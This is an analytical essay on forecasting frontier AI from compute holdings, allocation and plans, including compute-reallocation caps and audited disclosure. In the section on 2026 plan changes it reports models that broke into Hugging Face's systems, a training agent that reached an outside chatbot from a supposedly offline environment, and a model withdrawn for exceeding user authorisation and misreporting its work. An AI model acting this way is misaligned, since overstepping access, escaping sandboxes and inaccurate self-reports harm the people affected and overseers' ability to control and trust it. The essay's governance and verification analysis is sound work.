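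Problems like these are much worse for training than for serving customers. In a large training run, the chips repeatedly combine their results before they continue, so the fastest chips wait for the slowest ones and for the network. A small group of chips can answer a customer's question without waiting for the rest of the building. The site had been Grok's original training cluster, so the difficulty was probably in combining it with the newer sites rather than in training there.

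The technical problems may not be the whole explanation. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and had reason to want a large paying customer. It also told the US financial regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. This suggests SpaceX had not given up on the site, though it also had a legal reason to stress how little it depended on Anthropic.

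By September SpaceX was also renting capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI, even though Google owned more AI compute than any other company. Anthropic's listing documents, filed on 26 October, described amended agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports the same total. The payments were to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side could give notice before January 2027 under one agreement or March 2027 under the other. Anthropic was still renting from SpaceX in November 2026, and under those terms would continue to do so until at least April 2027.

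SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 to Anthropic. This left SpaceX with just over half of its December compute and gave Anthropic extra capacity equal to about a quarter of what it had been using that month. Someone who tracked only ownership would have missed both changes and expected Colossus 1 to train the next Grok. By the chip formula, the site's 300,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

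The forecast might not have been far wrong for Grok itself. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, which it planned to expand to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If it couldn't combine Colossus 1 with that site, the lease may have had very little effect on its next model. A better equipment inventory would also have helped. An analyst who knew about the mixed chips, the old network and the ten miles between campuses might have guessed that Colossus 1 was worth more as a rental, much as a better understanding of the SS-6 might have revealed the Soviet plan.

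The lease's effect on Anthropic's next model is harder to determine. Anthropic manages its chips as one shared pool, so running a customer's request in Memphis can free a chip elsewhere for research. Knowing that the site only served customers therefore wouldn't rule out that it contributed to training.

### Research speed and research compute

If moving chips into research speeds up progress, the next question is by how much. Some economists assume that the pace of progress depends on research compute raised to a power. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes it this way:

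dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and dF/dt is how quickly it rises. K is all the compute a developer has, and x is the share it gives to capability research. The function φ(F) accounts for better AI systems speeding up the research. The exponent ε sets how much extra compute helps. Gan uses ½, so four times the research compute doubles the pace.

In his scenario, F is 0 when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that gives half its compute to capability research moves from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months throughout, and by the end research is ten times as productive for the same compute.

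With ε = ½, research capacity doubles every 12 months. The number of months T that a developer needs with a different share x then follows from:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

For a share of 25%, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or about 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore adds only about four months. The same formula gives the other results below. The last column shows how long the period would last if total compute stayed constant and a developer with a 50% share still needed 18 months.

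| Share for capability research | Months with growing compute | Months with constant compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 25% | 22.1 | 25.5 |
| 12.5% | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| 5% | 33.1 | 56.9 |

The square root reduces the effect of a smaller share of compute, and growth in compute reduces it further because a slower developer reaches the later stages with more chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) extends this point to a developer that starts a year late. Because compute quadruples in a year in this scenario, that developer can repeat the full-speed path using one eighth of its compute instead of half.

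If this is roughly right, the division of compute matters a great deal for forecasting the next model and much less for forecasting several years ahead. A tenfold cut in research compute can determine whether there is a new model this quarter, but in Gan's scenario it less than doubles the time to the final milestone.

But Gan assumes the exponent rather than estimating it, and he describes his numbers as illustrative. The equation also treats compute for experiments, training runs and running AI researchers as interchangeable, although a large training run doesn't replace the experiments that tell the developer how to design it. Finally, Gan assumes that total compute grows at the same rate however the developer uses it. In practice, a developer that serves more customers can afford more chips, so a smaller research share may slow progress even less than the table suggests.

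Some of the compute can also go to safety research, which in Gan's scenario makes every later model less dangerous. He starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that an unrestrained race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers this to about 54%, while a shared limit on capability research, chosen to suit the developers as a group, lowers it to about 4%. Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so these figures show only how much the risk could depend on the division of compute if the assumptions held.

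### A proposal to slow progress by reallocating compute

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, wants governments to influence future capabilities by regulating how companies divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests requiring American companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities.

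Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made a more detailed proposal in November. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then move compute away from capabilities research. Their example looks like this, with rounded figures:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
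| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in the example has the same chips before and after, but less than a third as much compute for improving its models. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would add about a year before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates sharply. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

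The answer is about a year because the company's compute keeps growing. If it quadruples annually, 15% of next year's chips equals 60% of this year's, which is nearly the 64% the company started with. A cap on the share therefore holds a company back for about as long as its total compute takes to grow by the same factor as the share was cut, which is 12.6 months for a cut from 64% to 15%.

In Gan's equation, this is the longest delay the cap could cause, because the company also makes some progress while it waits. In his 18-month scenario, the delay is 9.1 months if the exponent is ½, 5.7 months if it is ¼ and 11.7 months if it is 1. Larsen and Dean's estimate is at the upper end of what this model allows, but the two aren't independent, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project. If compute only tripled each year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's total stock did in 2025,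 the maximum would rise to about 16 months.

The estimate also depends on the share companies start from. The 64% in the example is plausible for Anthropic, which gave at least 66% of its compute to training, research and internal use in early 2026, though some of that was presumably safety work. OpenAI's research share in 2025 was closer to 50%, and a 15% cap would cut less from such a company.

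Someone also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer, and they admit they can't define the boundary precisely. A broad definition would hold back some useful safety research, and a narrow one would let companies continue much of their capabilities work by calling it something else.

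Some critics doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion to delay. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises technologist Ramez Naam's argument that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, and that each further improvement takes more compute and money than the last. METR, however, examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but much of the data is private, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. If Naam is right, the cap would slow progress just as much but prevent a smaller danger.

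The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accepts the basic idea but not the timing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that governments first define when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous, and encourage companies to reallocate resources only after a company crosses that line. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. Waiting avoids capping compute unnecessarily. But if AI is already speeding up research when the government acts, companies will have less time before the next dangerous model, and a cap takes effect only gradually.

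A cap also has to cover every leading developer to achieve much. In Gan's model, when one developer cuts its research share and its rivals don't have to, the rivals slow down only partly, because each still gains from finishing first. He makes the same criticism of the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

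American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who could keep going. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, so a slower American frontier would slow them down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. It concludes that limits on compute would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. That conclusion looks optimistic for a delay as long as Larsen and Dean's. If American developers lost 12 months, they would stay ahead only if Chinese developers lost at least five or six months, which is most of the roughly seven months they gain by following the United States.

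## Whether plans can be known, trusted and used in a forecast

A forecaster who asks a company about its plans may get no answer, a false answer, or a true one that is out of date by the next quarter. Plans can therefore strongly influence what a company builds and still be of little use as evidence. The case for relying on the company's compute and tools instead is that they are easier to observe and slower to change.

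### How fast holdings change

Epoch AI has estimated lead times, meaning roughly how long a company waits between planning an investment in compute and being able to use it. They grow with the size of the investment:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
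| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to a project's lead time. This estimate is rough, since Epoch AI also puts it at eight months and considers four months plausible. Individual projects also vary widely. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years.

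These delays make the world's stock of AI chips fairly predictable a year or two ahead, because the factories that will make most of the chips already exist. They are much less useful for predicting how many chips one company will have, because it can take over chips that somebody else has installed. Anthropic gained the use of Colossus 1 within a couple of months of announcing the deal, whereas building a site of that size would normally have taken it a year or more. Because the original lease could end on 90 days' notice, Anthropic's access to the cluster may have been less lasting than its research strategy.

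Epoch AI expected longer lead times to slow the growth of AI companies' compute soon after 2025. Anthropic's compute spending still grew 3.8-fold in the year to mid-2026, so the slowdown hadn't reached that company by then. Even when the slowdown comes, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies give training a larger share of their chips, which a forecaster who knew only their total compute would miss.

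### Plans that changed in 2026

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but cancelled the release at the end of September. Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at the company, said the model had got worse in two respects, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) identifies these as staying within what the user had authorised and accurately telling the user what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead.

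A forecaster who relied on the October plan would have been wrong about which model came out, but would have expected a new version of Astra only two to seven weeks too early. The cancellation didn't make OpenAI less capable, because the company had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra and could still use it internally. The change of plan therefore mattered much less for forecasts of what OpenAI could do than for forecasts of what its customers could do.

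Google's plans changed more. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reports that Google no longer planned to release that model when it announced a bigger one, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Google released Argon first to selected cybersecurity partners and gave no date for a public release. In the meantime, it had reorganised its DeepMind laboratory, and several leaders of the Gemini work had left. Google owned more AI compute than any other company, so its compute holdings would not have predicted the delay any better than Pichai's announcement did.

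OpenAI also interrupted its training twice. In July, models it was testing broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. In mid-August the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure environments. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If it runs on the same chips, a given number of chips does about a sixth less of the monitored work.

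The second pause began after OpenAI found on 20 September that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that training restarted on 1 October, with stored copies of web pages in place of the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that OpenAI's test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected its training systems to the outside.

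The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows about 11% in 25 days. A forecaster looking several years ahead can ignore a delay that short, but one trying to predict OpenAI's next release in September couldn't.

News of the restart seems to have come out about three weeks late, since ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* is dated 24 October. OpenAI's last announcement had been true but went out of date in less than two weeks, so for most of that month, people relying on it would have wrongly believed that the company wasn't training its best models.

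These cases are well known because the plans failed, so they can't tell us how often plans fail. But it is possible to work out how much a given failure rate would matter. Suppose that each month a plan has a 10% chance of changing. The chance that it is still in force after t months is:

0.9^t

Now suppose a company intends to put 40% of its research compute into one final training run, while similar companies usually put in 10%. If the forecaster falls back on the usual figure whenever the plan changes, the expected share is:

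| Months ahead | Chance the plan still holds | Expected share for the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 32% |
| 12 | 28% | 18% |
| 24 | 8% | 12% |

Knowing the plan triples the estimate at three months but barely changes it at two years, when the forecaster would do about as well using the industry's usual practice. The 10% figure is invented, and a plan backed by a long contract should last longer than a release date announced in a speech.

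### What governments ask companies to report

Governments have asked companies about both their hardware and what they do with it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above a certain threshold and, separately, large computing clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes these clusters as exceeding 10^20 operations per second, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The cluster requirement could alert the government to a large concentration of chips before anyone had a training run to report.

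Even a rule about hardware can give different results depending on the numerical precision used to measure speed. At the 16-bit precision used earlier, 100,000 H100s perform 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the cluster threshold, but at 8-bit precision they perform about twice the threshold.

The European duty to notify depends partly on a developer's plans. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP, which can be before the model has done so. The Commission therefore gets earlier warning than it would from a rule about finished models, but only once the developer is sure, which may be shortly before training starts. In California, later training counts towards the threshold, so a developer whose first run ends just below 10^26 operations has to consider what further training it intends to do.

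American export controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later, define the restricted chips by performance. But whether the controls achieve their purpose also depends on who uses the chips after the sale and what for. Ansari points out that the controls include no way to check either, or to detect chips that reach a restricted buyer through a third country. Without such checks, a rule about end use relies on buyers to tell the truth, which is a serious weakness when the buyers a government most wants to stop also have the most reason to lie.

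More recent American bills concern how a company uses its own models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports summarising the catastrophic risks from internal use of their most advanced models. It would also require them to publish how they review risk assessments before using a model internally. Fist and colleagues support legislation of this kind, because companies currently disclose most information about automated AI research voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all. Outsiders can't get this information by counting chips or testing released models.

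### Auditing how a company used its compute

Companies could report what they have just done instead of what they intend to do. Larsen and Dean propose a system for this called verified compute allocation disclosure, which would also be needed to enforce the cap on capabilities research described in the previous section. The system has four steps.

First, the company logs every job run on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and datasets, any further jobs or AI agents the job started, and the agent, if any, that started the job. For customer work, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later uses the material in training. It also includes the text of the exchange, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

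Next, the company converts the different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers decide together which jobs count as capabilities research. These include generating training data and running a model internally to help train a better one. The company separately estimates idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment that isn't in use yet.

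The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research. Larsen and Dean suggest that the disclosure at first be part of the safety framework that California requires, and later appear in financial reports or another form where a false statement carries real legal liability.

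Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample is a stronger check than its size suggests. The company would draw projects in proportion to the compute they used, so if a fraction q of that compute is in the wrong category, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one misclassified project is about:

1 − (1 − q)^30

If 10% of the compute is misclassified, a report has a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If 2% is misclassified, the chance is only 45% for one report but 97% over the six or so reports in a quarter. Someone still has to recognise the project as misclassified from its description, which is harder when the boundary between safety and capabilities research is unclear.

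Larsen and Dean admit that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The 6% figure is their estimate for a proposed system, so it deserves less confidence than a measured error rate.

An error of six percentage points matters more to a regulator than to a forecaster. Suppose a company reports that 15% of its compute goes to capabilities research, but the true share is 21%. Under a 15% cap, the company would be doing 40% more of this work than allowed, which a regulator could hardly accept. A forecaster would still find the reported figure useful, because the best public estimate of final training runs' share of OpenAI's research compute could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

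Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research requires verified disclosure of how companies allocate their compute, including limits that don't mention compute. For example, a rule that a company must wait before using a new model internally is hard to enforce unless an auditor knows how the company is using all its chips. Lifland has medium confidence in this argument. I think it holds for rules that restrict what a company does internally, but a forecaster needs less and would benefit even from a disclosure that covered most of the chips.

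### What cloud companies and chips can confirm

An auditor who relies on a company's own logs needs some independent record to compare them with. Ansari rates 20 possible mechanisms by how ready they are. The ones that bear most directly on how a company uses its compute are:

| Source | What it can confirm | Main limit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, networking and power use | Cover only one provider's chips | Usable now |
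| Software that classifies jobs | Whether a job is AI training | Untested against deliberate concealment | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| Customer checks | Identity and stated purpose | Providers don't share the results | Near-term |
| Power meters | Large, steady electricity use | Can't separate AI from other heavy computing | Usable now for rough detection |
| Meters built into chips | Number of operations performed | No working prototype | Needs research |

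The classifying software identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model. When training jobs are rare, however, most of its flags can still be wrong. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 jobs, 20 of them are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 19 of the training jobs and 49 of the others, so only 28% of its flags are correct. Inside an AI company, nearly all the work is AI, so an auditor needs to separate safety research from capabilities research. The two can look identical in measurements of electricity and memory use.

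Metering power is a better way to detect very large runs than to learn what they are for. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. xAI's Colossus data center needs around 300 megawatts, 2,000 times as much. A load of that size is hard to hide, but the meter can't show whether the chips are training Grok or answering questions for Anthropic's customers.

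Meters built into chips would give the most direct count. H100s already have counters for the operations they perform, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years for them to spread widely. Together that is five and a half to eight years, much longer than most of the plans anyone would want to check.

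Agreements between rival states need the strongest checks, and Ansari finds that the mechanisms they need most are the least mature. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes equipment that governments could add to existing data centres to try to make checks available sooner. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to correct it. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and concluded in December that the tools still weren't ready to deploy.

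All five sources in the table concern present or past use. Only customer checks touch on intention, and then only by asking for it.

### Secrecy, false statements and gaming

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep plans secret, since a competitor could copy the design of their next training run. Fist and colleagues think this concern is manageable for general technical information, because most leading companies in the United States and China probably know it already. They make an exception for new breakthroughs and don't want laws that force companies to publish technical details. They also note that secrecy is fairly recent. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

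Confidential reports to a government avoid the competitive problem, but public forecasters learn nothing from them. Published percentages seem a reasonable compromise, because a competitor can learn little about building a model from the fact that 64% of another company's compute went to capabilities research.

A company may also misstate its plans, to impress investors or to reassure regulators. The more often companies make false announcements, the weaker the evidence an announcement provides. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will start a very large training run this quarter, and the company announces one. If companies planning such a run announce it 80% of the time, and companies not planning one announce it 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 67%. If companies not planning one announce it just 4% of the time, the probability rises to 95%. Legal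 liability and audits help by making false statements rarer.

Statements that hurt the company making them also deserve more trust. In its account of its August pause, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a company raising money would not normally invent. But the statement also partly served OpenAI's interest, because the company had just had a serious security failure and had reason to look careful.

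The third objection is that people change what they do once others measure it. If regulators cap a company's reported share of capabilities research, its staff have an incentive to reduce the reported share rather than the research. Larsen and Dean warn that this can happen without anyone deliberately lying. The objection also applies to holdings, since a developer can plan a training run to end just below a compute threshold. The problem is worse for plans and allocation because classifying a project takes more judgement than counting operations does.

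Even an honest plan gives less protection as hardware accumulates. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their compute keeps doubling every six months. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need only 5.7 months. The other country would have that long to find out and respond.

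Shorter warning requires more monitoring, which costs more. In the example, the monitoring is worth its cost to both countries for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if it costs half as much. Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and they depend heavily on assumed payoffs, but the mechanism is more general. Even if neither country's intentions have changed since the first day, a change of mind would take effect sooner as holdings grow, so each country has to check the other's plans more often.

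### When past use is the better guide

A company's recent use of compute is a separate kind of evidence from its holdings and its plans. It is harder to fake than an intention, because the work has already been done and left records. It also reflects many small decisions that no executive would think to mention in describing strategy. If a company has given about a tenth of its research compute to final runs for years, and says without explanation that it will give half next year, a forecaster should probably expect a share closer to a tenth.

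Past use should predict better than a stated intention when circumstances are stable, when people can state the intention without effort or risk, or when the forecast extends further ahead than plans usually last. For example, Soviet leaders could talk of a large missile force with little effort or risk, and the slow pace of test flights was a better guide than their claims.

A stated intention is better evidence of how a chip cluster will be used than its past use when something has changed that past use doesn't yet reflect, especially if a contract backs the intention. At Colossus 1, for example, the lease to Anthropic was better evidence than the site's history of training Grok. A new cluster has no past use to base a forecast on.

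Past use also predicts future use better for some companies than for others. A forecast that repeated the previous year's split would have underestimated OpenAI's inference share in 2025 by a factor of nearly two, but the same method gave a much smaller error for Anthropic in 2026.

More frequent reporting would reduce this error. If OpenAI had published its compute allocation every two weeks in autumn 2026, readers would have seen work on its most capable models drop in late September and recover in October, probably before the company announced the restart. The figures wouldn't have shown that OpenAI was about to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company had already used the compute to train that model.
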